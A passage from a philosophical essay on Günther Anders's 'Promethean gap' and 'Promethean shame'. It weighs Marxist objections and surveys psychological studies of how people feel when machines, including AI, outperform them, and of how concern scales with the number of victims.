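Anders agrees with defenders of enhancement that human beings have no fixed essence to protect. According to Political Theology, his early term for the human condition, *Unbestimmtheit* ("indeterminacy"), can mean both that nothing finally settles what people are and that they have no given purpose. Like Dupuy, he condemns those who remake themselves out of shame at not being products. Yet he also says that people's feelings are too small and ought to grow.

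Anders therefore needs a standard that forbids one kind of change and demands another, and he cannot get it from human nature. His complaint is also uncomfortably similar to the one he attacks, since both seem to measure people against their equipment. The air force instructor faulted the body for not keeping up with the aircraft, and Anders faults our feelings for not keeping up with the bomb.

The best defence of Anders is that he judges our feelings by what the victims deserve. The people who died at Hiroshima would have deserved mourning even if an earthquake had killed them, and the bomb only made it possible for a few others to be responsible for so many deaths. On this reading his position is consistent: people may change themselves for their own sake, or for the sake of those whom their actions affect, but not to suit a machine. The soldiers on the platform may therefore have their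 new legs. But most cases involve both kinds of motive, and the rule does not settle them. The pilot in the centrifuge is adapting to his aircraft and also trying to stay alive, and the bookkeeper who takes the drug is adapting to the machine and also keeping her wages.

The rule also doesn't specify how much feeling is enough, and Anders doubted that more is always better. Persson and Savulescu face the same question in a more practical form, because someone would have to set the dose, and whoever set it would start with the same narrow sympathies as everyone else.

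Dupuy avoids this difficulty by asking people to limit what they make, but he then has to explain how they would know when to stop if their feelings do not change. Jeremiah did not see what he had done until the golem told him, and people who build a hydrogen bomb get no such warning from it.

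## The objection that capital, not technology, is to blame

Dupuy asks people to limit what they make, but Marxists object that most people have no say in what gets made. In a capitalist economy the owners of firms decide what to produce, and competition pushes them towards whatever sells at a profit. On this view Anders noticed a real gap but blamed machines and human nature for the effects of an economic system.

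### Marx's lag and Anders's gap

Anders compared the Promethean gap with Marx's account of base and superstructure. Marx held that law, politics and culture form a "superstructure" resting on an economic "base", the way a society produces things. The base changes first and the superstructure follows late, as when lawmakers go on regulating guilds long after factories have put the craftsmen out of business. Anders saw the same lag in the Promethean gap, but he thought Marx had found only "one example among many", as Dawsey quotes him.

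This changes Marx's theory more than Anders's wording suggests. For Marx, changes in the base eventually change the superstructure. Van Munster and Sylvest point out that in Anders's version a widening distance replaces this causal link, so nothing guarantees that imagination will catch up. Anders also leaves out class. In Marx's theory, the lag leads to conflict because some people profit from the old arrangements and others suffer under them. Anders says that nobody is immune from the gap, "irrespective of personal status and differences in rank", so in his view the bomb poses the same problem for every class.

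Anders is right that the bomb would kill the mill owner along with the mill hands. But the class of the people who decided to build it and made money from it may still matter.

### An owner who can imagine

The Marxist objection can hold even if Anders is right about imagination. Suppose the exercises in the "Commandments" work on the owner of the bookkeeper's valve firm. He pictures the burnt city, mourns the dead and cancels the contract. A rival takes the order. The owner's sales fall, his bank grows impatient, and within a few years he has to sell the firm to someone with fewer scruples. If competition works like this, closing the gap in one owner's mind only changes which firm supplies the bomb makers.

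Anders could answer that everyone must refuse together, as in his product strike. But whether people can organise such a refusal depends on who can dismiss them and who pays them while they strike.

### Toscano on machinery and wages

Toscano connects the gap with what Marx called the organic composition of capital, roughly the ratio of a firm's spending on machinery and materials to its spending on wages. Say the valve firm spends £50,000 a year on each, a ratio of 1. A competitor installs automatic lathes and cuts its prices, so the firm has to buy the lathes too. It now spends £80,000 on machinery and materials and £20,000 on wages, a ratio of 4. Nobody intended to make the workers look small beside the equipment, but competition had that effect. Marx expected the ratio to rise throughout the economy because every firm is under the same pressure.

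Toscano also thinks capital helps to hide what machines do. Anders complained that modern equipment no longer shows its purpose, and he mocked a realist painter who wanted to paint the atom bomb, since its outside reveals nothing about it. Toscano adds that economic value is invisible too. Someone looking at a lathe cannot see the loan that paid for it or the price its products have to beat.

This explains well why machinery grows, but not why imagination fails to grow with it. A ratio of 4 doesn't measure whether the remaining workers can picture a bombed city. Toscano writes that Marx's analysis should "supplement or sublate" Anders's, where "sublate" means absorb into a larger theory, and he admits that the full critique still has to be carried out. The choice between the two verbs matters because a supplement would leave Anders's account of the faculties intact.

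Toscano's other, more practical suggestion is to separate the gap from the shame and treat the gap as something people could bridge together, with the help of technology. His example is the Soviet film-maker Dziga Vertov, who wrote that we cannot improve our eyes but "can endlessly perfect the camera". Like Anders, Vertov thought the body hardly changes, but he was not ashamed of it. Toscano thinks that early Soviet film, by cutting between scattered workplaces, might have let workers see one another and the whole they belonged to. He concedes, though, that Soviet artists later celebrated the Moscow–Volga canal, a project that crushed the people who worked on it. The state owned the film studios by then, but that did not make the pictures more truthful.

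### Fuchs on platforms

Anders called the television viewer an unpaid homeworker who helps produce a mass audience and even buys the set himself. In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs applies this to social media and search engines. People who post and search produce data, which companies use to sell targeted advertising. Fuchs regards this as labour and sees a new version of the gap between doing and feeling, because users work without feeling exploited.

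Fuchs attributes this to ownership. In Marx's "commodity fetishism", relations between people look like relations between things. He thinks platforms reverse this, because users experience only the company of their friends and do not notice that something is for sale. His remedy is non-commercial media, and he would like an online successor to *Club 2*, an Austrian public television programme where guests with opposing views argued live, uncensored and with no fixed end time.

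But Fuchs stretches the Promethean gap a long way. Anders was writing about effects too large to imagine, whereas a user could understand the sale of targeted advertising in five minutes if the company explained it plainly. Concealment and inattention are enough to explain why many users don't think about it, and ownership probably explains such cases better than the limits of human faculties do.

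Anders himself sometimes blamed capital. In the television essay he argues that the "commodity character" of broadcasts makes every subject equally harmless, and he later wrote that his thirst for Coca-Cola was not really his own, since the producer had created it to satisfy a thirst for profit. Toscano notes that Anders distinguishes three forms of the gap in volume two: we can make more than we can imagine, more than we can use, and more than we can even be brought to need. Profit helps to explain the gaps in use and need. A firm that has sold everybody a refrigerator must persuade them to want another, and Anders suggests that an honest prayer today would be "Give us this day our daily hunger". The gap between making and imagining is harder to explain by profit.

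### Dawsey on who could resist

Dawsey asks, if all human beings share the failure, what becomes of competition, class conflict and the pursuit of surplus value (the part of the workers' output that owners keep). He also wonders whether Anders gave up on class because he was writing in the mid-1950s, a time of unexpected prosperity. He warns that the theory may hinder the struggle for a freer society if these questions go unanswered. He mentions the charge of "fetishism", meaning here that power some people have over others is treated as if it belonged to machines.

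Dawsey's most pointed question is who could resist. Many Marxists thought workers discovered their common interests in the factory, but Anders thought they learned obedience there. He called the result *Gleichschaltung*, the Nazis' term for forcing German institutions into line.

The lack of anyone to resist does not refute Anders, since a discouraging theory may still be true, but it is a problem for his remedies. He modelled the product strike on German armaments workers, who were able to stop production because they acted together as workers. His remedy therefore depends on collective action by the working class, which he had written off.

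### Anders's answer

Anders accepted that people profit from weapons. In a note in volume two he accuses the American heavy-industry lobby of using false statistics about Soviet arms production to create a demand for weapons. But he thought people's lack of freedom came from technology "to a much greater extent" than from property relations, so he did not expect the end of capitalism to free them. A new government takes over the same assembly lines, telephones and reactors, and keeps developing them. He granted that Washington and Moscow had very different programmes, but thought the difference mattered less every year.

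Anders's best example is the Soviet practice of honouring factory shifts that produced more in less time than others. He says the workers were really racing a machine that ran faster than those elsewhere, and barely keeping up. No shareholder gained from the race, yet these workers were in the same position as the worker who falls behind on the conveyor belt.

Anders even asked whether planning might make things worse. Planners may follow the requirements of technology so closely that they put human needs second, whereas a disorderly economy with many owners might leave a few "loopholes" for freedom. The idea sounded ultra-reactionary to him too, but he thought it would be cowardly to avoid the question just because reactionaries would like the answer.

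This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks nationalising the factories is enough. It is weaker against a Marxist who says that Soviet workers never controlled their factories and only exchanged owners for officials. Anders wrote in 1969 of the two economic systems that his conclusions about machines are "valid for both or else are not valid for either one". Unlike much of what he wrote, this bold claim could be shown to be false.

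### One bomb, two economies

The American and Soviet nuclear programmes seem to offer a test of this objection. The United States relied heavily on private companies, though profit was not always their motive. During the war the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs and a fee of one dollar. The Soviet Union had no private arms makers, but it tested its first atom bomb four years after Hiroshima. By 1986, when the world total reached a record 69,368 warheads according to figures Fuchs cites, the Soviet arsenal was larger than the American one. People evidently do not need private profit to build weapons whose effects they cannot imagine.

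A Marxist can reply that the Soviet Union armed itself because a capitalist rival had done so first. Two states can trap each other just as two valve firms can, so the comparison does not show what a socialist country would do in a socialist world. This is fair, but it shifts the blame from capital to rivalry, and states were arming against each other long before capitalism. Another reply is that the Soviet Union was really "state capitalist". Anyone who argues this needs to say beforehand what a non-capitalist economy would look like, because otherwise they could call any country that builds a bomb capitalist.

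However, the comparison supports Anders less than he supposed, because the fact that people built warheads does not show what they could imagine. Soviet leaders had just come through a war that killed more than twenty million of their people and left many of their cities in ruins. Perhaps they could picture a destroyed city very well, and built the bomb because they feared it would happen again.

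Fuchs's figures also show that the world total of warheads had fallen to 15,395 by 2016, a drop of more than three-quarters. The main change was political, since the Cold War had ended and governments had agreed to cut their arsenals. People still knew how to build warheads, and they had probably not become much better at imagining the deaths these would cause. So incentives can greatly reduce what people make even if their imagination doesn't improve. But this is awkward for a Marxist who blames capitalism in particular, because Russia was adopting capitalism during the same years.

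### Asking the man himself

Schraube objects that Anders seldom asks people how well they imagine what they make, which can't be found out without asking them. Anders wanted to "torture" things until they confessed. He looked for the way of acting that a device imposes and predicted from it what its users would become. Writing about players of pachinko, a Japanese gambling machine, he proposes, "Let's ask the man himself", but then moves straight on to the conditions of modern work. He also began his analysis of television when Europe had no regular programmes, so he had few viewers to ask.

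Schraube calls this "pseudo-concreteness", a fault Anders had found in Heidegger in 1948. Schraube objects that Anders usually leaves out how the same device can mean different things to different people, depending on what they do with it. He does not think Anders was a determinist, since Anders worried about people losing their freedom and so must have thought they had some. He also credits Anders with talking at length with radiation victims in Hiroshima.

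Volume two has an example that Schraube does not mention. In an automated factory in Marl, in West Germany, Anders met a man whose job was to watch a little green light, and asked him what he did in the evenings. "Naturally, football," the man said, and he also lifted weights twice a week. Anders concluded that workers whose jobs have become too light secretly miss hard labour. That is possible, but people with physically hard jobs, such as coal miners, also play football, and the man may simply have enjoyed it.

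Fuchs is open to the same objection. He infers how users feel from how the companies make money, but a user who knows all about the advertising and considers it a fair exchange for a free service isn't failing to feel anything.

### Changing the owner and keeping the machines

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if ownership changed but the technology stayed the same. Suppose the workers buy the valve firm and keep the lathes, the computing machine and the customers. The bookkeeper now sees the contracts and has a vote on them. If private ownership caused the gap, she should soon know more about the bombs, be better able to picture what they do, and feel more about it. Anders would not expect her to be able to mourn a bombed city, though he would expect her to know more and perhaps to pay more attention, since he believed that people stop taking in whatever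 they have no say in.

A Marxist could object that the worker-owned firm still has to compete. To test this, a researcher would also need to study a privately owned firm with guaranteed orders, whose owner could turn down the bomb contract without going bankrupt. If its staff faced the facts more readily than the worker-owners did, competition would be more to blame than ownership. If neither worker ownership nor guaranteed orders changed what people could imagine or feel, Anders's explanation would look much more plausible.

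The researcher would have to ask about conduct as well as feelings, for instance how much pay the bookkeeper would give up to be rid of the contract. Ownership may well affect conduct more than feeling. The worker-owners could cancel the contract at a single meeting even if none of them had been able to mourn, or they could vote to keep it because their wages depend on it.

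## Do people feel shame before superior machines?

By 1979 Anders had begun to doubt that machines made people ashamed. He says so in a footnote to the introduction of volume two, where the main text discusses attempts to give machines' work back to people, for instance by replacing ticket machines with ticket clerks. Anders writes that he has "never encountered" the shame one might expect in clerks who do a machine's job less well than the machine did, and that such shame may not exist. He says he may have presented a postulate as a fact in 1956 and strayed into "Philosophy Fiction", in which case he would have to revoke the theory.

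The retraction is tentative, and "this kind of shame" may refer only to the clerks, in which case Anders is not retracting what he said about T. at his exhibition. But Anders then keeps only the sense of the English word "shame" that means humiliation, which is a large concession. Losing her job to a machine can humiliate a clerk even if she thinks the machine is a stupid box that swallows coins. To feel Promethean shame, she would have to think the box was better than she is. Anders also remarks that if the shame does not exist, people have something else to be ashamed of, because it is not very honourable to resign oneself to being like a thing.

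### What would count as evidence

If Anders was right in 1956, a person who compares herself with a superior machine should think less of herself, want to hide, and wish to be more like the machine. Each of these signs can have another cause. A bookkeeper may feel worthless because she expects to lose her job, but then guaranteeing her wages should cheer her up. She may hide her mistakes because her colleagues would laugh at them, but then she should be calm when nobody else can see her results. She may also wish to be like the machine because she admires it, without thinking less of herself.

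Psychologists already separate some of these reactions. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat* (2026), which covers six studies of people's willingness to work with AI, distinguishes "realistic threat", such as the threat to jobs, from "uniqueness threat", the worry that machines will take away what makes human beings special. Uniqueness threat is nearly the opposite of Anders's subject, though the two sound alike, because someone who fears losing what is special about human beings still values being one, whereas T. wished he were something else.

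### Confidence in the company of AI

The largest set of experiments on comparison with AI found that people's confidence went up. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) showed people the same jokes, stories, poems and pictures, but told some that generative AI had made them and others that another person had. Across eleven experiments with 6,801 participants, those who believed the work was AI's felt more confident of their own creative ability, and this could make them more willing to try the activity. The quality of the work made no difference, because people assumed that AI is less creative than humans.

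That assumption limits how far the result bears on Anders, whose theory concerns machines that people regard as superior. Reich and Teeny also looked at factual tasks, where people think AI is as good or better, and found a weaker boost, which is still not shame. But the experiments compared the effect of AI with that of a human rival, so a superior machine might lower people's confidence somewhat, as a superior person does.

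Using AI seems to raise confidence too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people who work with AI overrate their own competence at every level of skill. In a randomised experiment it describes, participants' confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and people who had worked with a confident system remained more confident after it was gone.

The evidence that machines lower people's view of themselves comes mostly from skilled work. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, asked 50 people to watch videos of a team meeting that included an AI and to imagine working there. When the AI was less competent or took less initiative, participants generally felt more ownership of the work, found the job more meaningful and were in a better mood. So a machine's ability can itself make a job less satisfying. But the sample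 was small, the participants only imagined the job, and people can find a job less meaningful without thinking less of themselves.

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that software developers who had handed coding to AI said they were losing their sense of authorship and their professional pride. One asked, "Can I stand behind it once it has made it?" Testers, who had never written the code, worried more about the standing of their role. This fits what Anders wrote about pride in one's work, but these developers miss their craft and want it back, whereas someone who had taken the machine's side would be glad to be rid of it.

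Programmers react to AI in different ways. *Fear of AI is nothing new*, published by Writing Slowly, contrasts two blog posts from February 2026. Greg Knauss, a software engineer, wrote about becoming expendable and felt that "nothing I can do matters". Manton Reece, who has also made software for many years, saw a chance to build things that had been out of reach. A guaranteed salary would probably not fully console Knauss, so he is one of the better candidates for Promethean shame as Anders described it. But he mourns the loss of his usefulness and does not wish he had been manufactured rather than born.

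A lower opinion of oneself can also be correct. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) cites evidence that endoscopists who get used to working with AI become worse at working without it. An endoscopist who notices this decline in her own work and loses confidence has learned something about her skills.

*The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured shame directly in three experiments with 772 participants in China and the United States. In the last experiment, participants did a real task before receiving criticism of it. Criticism from a human boss made people more ashamed than criticism from AI did, but criticism from AI did more to lower their confidence that they could do the work, presumably because they took it to be objective. This is awkward for Anders, whose argument needs shame and lowered confidence to go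 together.

Anders may still have a case, because the people who felt more ashamed before a boss than before an AI were those who thought they knew little about AI. Li and colleagues had predicted that people who knew more would take an AI's verdict more seriously and feel as ashamed before it as before a boss. If they are right, this kind of shame could spread as people learn to respect machines' verdicts. Still, the AI in these experiments judged people's work and did not do that work better than they did.

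People also seem to measure themselves mainly against other people. Participants in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) found it gentler to compare their exercise with an AI partner's than with a person's, and had trouble treating the comparison as real competition. When a colleague does well with the help of AI, employees compare themselves with the colleague. Wang (2026) studied this in *Inspired or entitled?*, using an experiment with 240 employees and a field study of 360 employee-supervisor pairs. Employees whose tasks depended on the successful colleague tried to learn from them. Those who worked separately felt they deserved the same rewards, and their performance fell.

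The best evidence that people wish to be like the machine is indirect. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), participants presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them than when they expected a person to. The effect was small, about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and stronger among younger people. Participants were adopting what they took to be the machine's standards, as Anders would have predicted. But job applicants also tell human interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. To show that participants wanted to be like a machine, a researcher would have to find them acting analytically when they had nothing to gain by it.

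### Hiding the help

Some people hide their use of AI at work, and they have good reason to. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. The experiments found that people expect others to think them less competent and less motivated for using AI, and that others do judge them this way.

*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task. The AI group expected managers and colleagues to find them lazier and easier to replace, and were less willing to say which tool they had used. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody, and rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent. In the third,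 1,718 people acted as managers and chose whom to hire, knowing that their own pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Managers who never used AI tended to avoid candidates who used it every day, while managers who often used AI tended to prefer them.

Other researchers have found the same penalty elsewhere. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues report that 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code and rated its author's competence 9 per cent lower when they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,030 participants rated family doctors who said they used AI as colder and less competent than those who said they never did.

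This resembles the shame Anders described in that it involves both concealment and a machine, but here people hide the machine's help from other people. A bookkeeper who secretly uses a calculator wants to be seen as someone who can add, whereas T., as Anders understood him, would have wanted to be taken for the calculator itself.

Participants judged employees who had help from a colleague less harshly than those who used AI, although both needed help. This counts against the reply, which a defender of Anders might make, that using AI is embarrassing because it reveals that one needs it. Promethean shame should also not depend on office culture, yet the penalty for using AI varies with the opinions of whoever is watching. In the fourth experiment that Dolan describes, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared when the task was digital and plainly suited to AI, and frequent users of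 AI were less inclined to think other users lazy. The software company Atlassian, in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, reports that AI users hardly seem lazy to colleagues in firms that celebrate the technology. It also found that nearly 80 per cent of office workers say they are entirely open about using AI, though people who hide it may also hide it from a survey.

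People may even turn to a machine to avoid shame when they have something embarrassing to discuss. In three experiments that MIT Sloan describes, most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI, but this preference reversed when they would have to reveal something embarrassing. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people were less afraid of being judged badly after receiving support from AI than from a person. These participants seem to have relied on the machine not seeing them, at least not as a person would, whereas Anders thought people feel seen by things.

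### Go and chess

Anders thought about people whom a machine had beaten at something they cared about, and the Go player Lee Sedol is a famous example. In March 2016 Lee, one of the best players in the world, lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo. During the match he apologised for being powerless and said that he had lost, not humanity. He retired in November 2019 and told a Korean news agency that even if he became the world's number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

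Lee had come to think less of what he could achieve. He had also been in dispute with South Korea's Go association for years, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason to stop. Unlike T., who put his hands behind his back, Lee did not hide. In December 2019 he played a farewell match in front of the cameras against another program, HanDol, and won the first of three games with a handicap in his favour. His remark about number one sounds like a champion's disappointment that his title no longer means he is the best.

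The players who stayed got better. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved after programs overtook human players, and professionals began to try more moves that nobody had played before. This does not prove that they were unashamed, because a person can work hard out of shame. Anders might even have seen human engineering in the way professionals memorize a program's openings, although they do it to beat one another.

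Chess players have had longer to get used to superior machines. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and programs on ordinary phones now play better than any human. Commentators sometimes praise a surprising human move as a "computer move", so chess players accept the machine's standard for a good move. But they do not seem to have concluded that humans should stop playing, and by the end of 2022 the website Chess.com had more than 100 million registered members.

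The popularity of chess is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Most of those members are amateurs whom thousands of people could beat before any computer could, so they had no chance of being the best even without computers. If Promethean shame exists in games, it probably affects a few people at the very top and would not show up in a count of website members.

### Mathematicians in 2026

The best mathematicians found themselves in Lee's position in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Three days later Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies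 were using famous problems as benchmarks, and that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, develops the same complaint. The proof ran to 166 pages, with 616,000 lines of computer-checked code, and as far as he knew no one had read it all. He accepts that machines help with proofs, as they have since the 1970s, but for him the turning point comes "where the understanding leaves". This is close to Arendt's fear that know-how would separate from thought. He also quotes Diego Córdoba, who had worked on related equations for years with Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Asked what he had to set against ChatGPT, OpenAI and Claude, Córdoba answered, "I have Luis", and said the two worked with pencil and paper.

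None of these mathematicians takes the machine's side. They accept that it is better at finding proofs but deny that finding proofs is the point of their work. Gamburd can show that mathematicians held this view long before machines surpassed them, which counts against dismissing it as sour grapes. More than a century ago, Henri Poincaré wrote that knowing nothing blocks the route to a theory is not enough to understand it. He also imagined a machine that would turn assumptions into theorems as a Chicago factory turned pigs into sausages.

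Gamburd fears that mathematicians will start hiding their unpublished ideas so that AI companies cannot take them, much as in the sixteenth century Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his solution of the cubic equation only under an oath of secrecy. That would be a great loss to mathematics, but they would be doing it to protect their ideas rather than out of shame.

Fields medallists are an unusual sample. They have secure jobs and lasting fame, so it is easy to rule out fear for their livelihoods, but the same advantages also protect them from feeling worthless. A doctoral student who has spent three years on a problem that a machine then solves in an afternoon might feel something different. Hardly anyone would admit to that feeling in a public declaration.

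### Carr on makers who abstain

Nicholas Carr argued in 2026 that AI brings shame to everyone who makes things, including those who refuse to use it. He starts from Arendt's *homo faber*, the human being as maker, who builds a lasting world and is proud of it. AI can now make things too, so Carr calls it *machina faber*. He proposes renaming the human maker *homo fictor*, from a Latin verb meaning both "to fashion" and "to feign". He says that people who write or compose with AI will always know they are frauds, even if they deny being ashamed. In his view, people who abstain cannot prove it, and others will suspect them anyway. His example is the thriller writer Andrea Bartz, who dreads the day a reader asks whether she actually wrote her book.

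Carr treats two different troubles as one. Someone who uses AI without saying so is deceiving someone and may well feel like a fraud, but this is ordinary guilt about a lie, and she can end it by telling the truth. The developer who asked whether he could stand behind his code is better evidence for Carr, since he seems to have been troubled without deceiving anyone. Many other users apparently feel no such thing, since AI often makes people more confident in their abilities, so Carr's "always" is too strong. His remark about denial has the same fault as Anders's.

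Bartz fears that readers may think badly of her for something she has not done. This is unpleasant and she can do little about it, but she would not feel it alone on an island, and it would vanish if her readers could know how she works. She is also proud of having written her novels, which is why the question would hurt. She is afraid that people will mistake her work for a product, unlike Anders's ashamed human being, who would like to be mistaken for one.

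### How to look for the shame itself

The evidence supports a modest version of what Anders said, though it doesn't show that anyone is ashamed of having been born. Some people whose skill was central to their lives, including software developers and at least one Go champion, do feel diminished when a machine acquires it. Casual users more often feel cleverer than they are. How long either feeling lasts is unclear, because most experiments recorded what people said soon after reading a description or looking at a picture. Lee's disappointment lasted for years, but chess players as a group have lived with superior machines for almost three decades without much sign of distress.

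A study could test whether people feel shame before superior machines by recruiting people who care about a skill but do not earn a living from it, such as retired bookkeepers, so that fear for their jobs could not affect the result. Each would do a set of accounts and then learn that a rival had done far better. The rival would be a machine for half of them and a person with the same score for the other half. Some would know that former colleagues were going to see the results, while the rest would read them alone and anonymously. Some of those who lost to the machine would also read that no human could have come close to its score.

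The researchers would ask each bookkeeper how ashamed she felt and how good she thought she was. They would also observe whether she kept or deleted the record of her attempt, which nobody else would ever see. Before a second round, she could practise in her own way or drill the machine's method, which she would know gave her no advantage. Embarrassment should fade when she is alone, and disappointment when she reads that everyone would have lost. On Anders's theory, she would still be ashamed, and more so than if a person had beaten her. She would delete the record and drill the machine's method.

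The researchers would have to state in advance that a bookkeeper who stays calm and keeps her record counts against the theory. They should also retest the same people after a year of daily work with the machine. Anders was describing a condition of the whole age, so a feeling that wore off within a year would be something much smaller, like the shock of a first visit to an exhibition.

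## Do imagination and feeling fail when consequences are large?

The Promethean gap is easier to test than Promethean shame, because researchers can change the number of victims and see whether people respond differently. Anders left open whether feeling reaches a limit or declines as the number rises, and economists and psychologists have looked for both patterns. Most of their evidence is about what people would pay to prevent deaths. It bears on his theory only indirectly, because Anders was writing about mourning and repenting deaths that people had caused.

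### Eighty dollars, whatever the number of birds

The best-known experiment followed the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages based on surveys of what the public would pay to protect nature, so it hired researchers to find out whether such surveys were accurate. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports that 1,205 visitors to two shopping malls near Atlanta filled in a questionnaire about covering ponds of waste oil to save migrating waterfowl, which die when they land in them. The questionnaire had three versions, which differed only in the number of birds the covers were said to save each year (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000).

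The average offers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The average was only a tenth higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, and that difference could have been due to chance. If people had valued each bird equally, the average would have risen from $80 to $800 for 20,000 birds and $8,000 for 200,000. Researchers use the term scope insensitivity when concern rises little or not at all with the number of victims.

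Desvousges and colleagues predicted only that the offers for ducks would go up, not that they would reach $8,000. In a second experiment, people on average offered more to reduce the damage from small oil spills alone than to reduce it from all spills, including the small ones.

These results suited Exxon, which did not want to pay damages based on such surveys, although one of the researchers writes that the company had no influence on the design. A better reason for caution is that people's answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers asked people to name a sum for preventing oil damage, 3 per cent named $1,000 or more, but when they asked other people whether they would pay $1,000, 34 per cent said yes. Many of these people probably had no definite sum in mind and were expressing approval. If $25 is what one usually gives to a good cause, a shopper can offer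 it without considering how she feels about the birds, so we can't infer from her offer whether those feelings have reached a limit.

### Slovic's curve

The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks feeling is the problem. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic 2023, first published in 2007), he uses "psychic numbing" for people's indifference to suffering on a large scale. He compares it with how the senses work. People notice changes in proportion to what is already there, so a candle makes a great difference in a dark cellar and none in a sunlit room. In some experiments, perceived brightness grows with the square root of the light's intensity, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

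If concern for lives followed the same curve, and one death counted as 1, then 100 deaths would count as 10 and a million deaths as 1,000. Each of the million victims would count for a thousandth as much as a single victim. Slovic gives the example that saving 88 lives hardly feels different from saving 87. On the square-root curve, the 88th life adds about a twentieth of what the first one did.

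The square-root rule is borrowed from vision, and there is no particular reason it should hold for deaths. If the shoppers in Atlanta had followed it, they would have offered about $800 for 200,000 birds, but their offers seemed to level off instead.

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment in which people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, about eleven times as many lives for the same money. People seem to have been thinking about proportions. In a later experiment, students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98 per cent of 150 people than to one that would save 150 people. The measure they preferred would save three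 fewer lives, but it is easier to see that 98 per cent is a good result than to judge how good it is to save 150 people.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) asked again whether it is better to save 4,500 people out of 11,000 or out of 250,000. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that three attempts to repeat the first of the 1997 studies found the opposite of numbing. The habit of thinking in proportions may therefore be less general than Slovic supposed.

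Slovic himself thinks the curve is too gentle to explain why people ignore genocide. If it were right, people would respond strongly to the first deaths and keep responding as the toll rose. But in all of 2004, the American network ABC spent 18 minutes of its nightly news on the genocide in Darfur. Slovic therefore proposes that compassion collapses, and that people feel less for many victims than for one. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who wrote that he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet talked impersonally about a hundred million dead in a nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." Anders said much the same about himself, and both men were probably describing their own experience accurately.

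### Bigger disasters in a brain scanner

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, looked for this collapse in the brain. First they asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood projects. On average, participants gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain, but only £7.04 per person to save a group of nearly 11,000. The group's total was about £76,000, less than six times as much money for almost 11,000 times as many people. The budget ruled out a proportional amount, which would have been over £142 million, but it does not explain why participants gave less than £15,000 in total to save five people, hardly more than they gave to save one.

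In the scanner, the participants read headlines about real people in danger and learned that they might lose credits in a lottery. Some brain areas responded more strongly when more credits were at stake. No area responded more strongly when more British lives were at stake, and many responded less. For people abroad, the response was weak for one person, stronger for moderate numbers and weak again for the largest. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler consider this consistent with a collapse of compassion.

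But other results from the same participants point the other way. After the scan, they rated headlines more negatively when more people were involved. In three brain areas that researchers associate with feeling for other people's pain, the difference in response between reading "dead" and reading "alive" grew with the number of victims. The participants evidently registered that a bigger disaster was worse. Because the experiment had only 25 participants and a scan cannot measure compassion directly, it does not show that they felt less for many victims than for one.

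### One child and three million

Charities have long assumed that people give more when they read about one named child than when they read statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested this by letting people who had just earned money in another experiment give up to $5 of it to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali at risk of starvation. Another read statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. A third group read both.

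According to Slovic, people who read about Rokia alone gave far more than people who read only the statistics. Those who read both gave an average of $1.43, which was not reliably more than the $1.14 from those who read only the statistics. Small and colleagues also found that people who had been taught that donors favour single victims gave less to the single victim and no more to the many. Anders wanted people to train their imagination, but this result suggests that telling them how badly it works might only make them care less.

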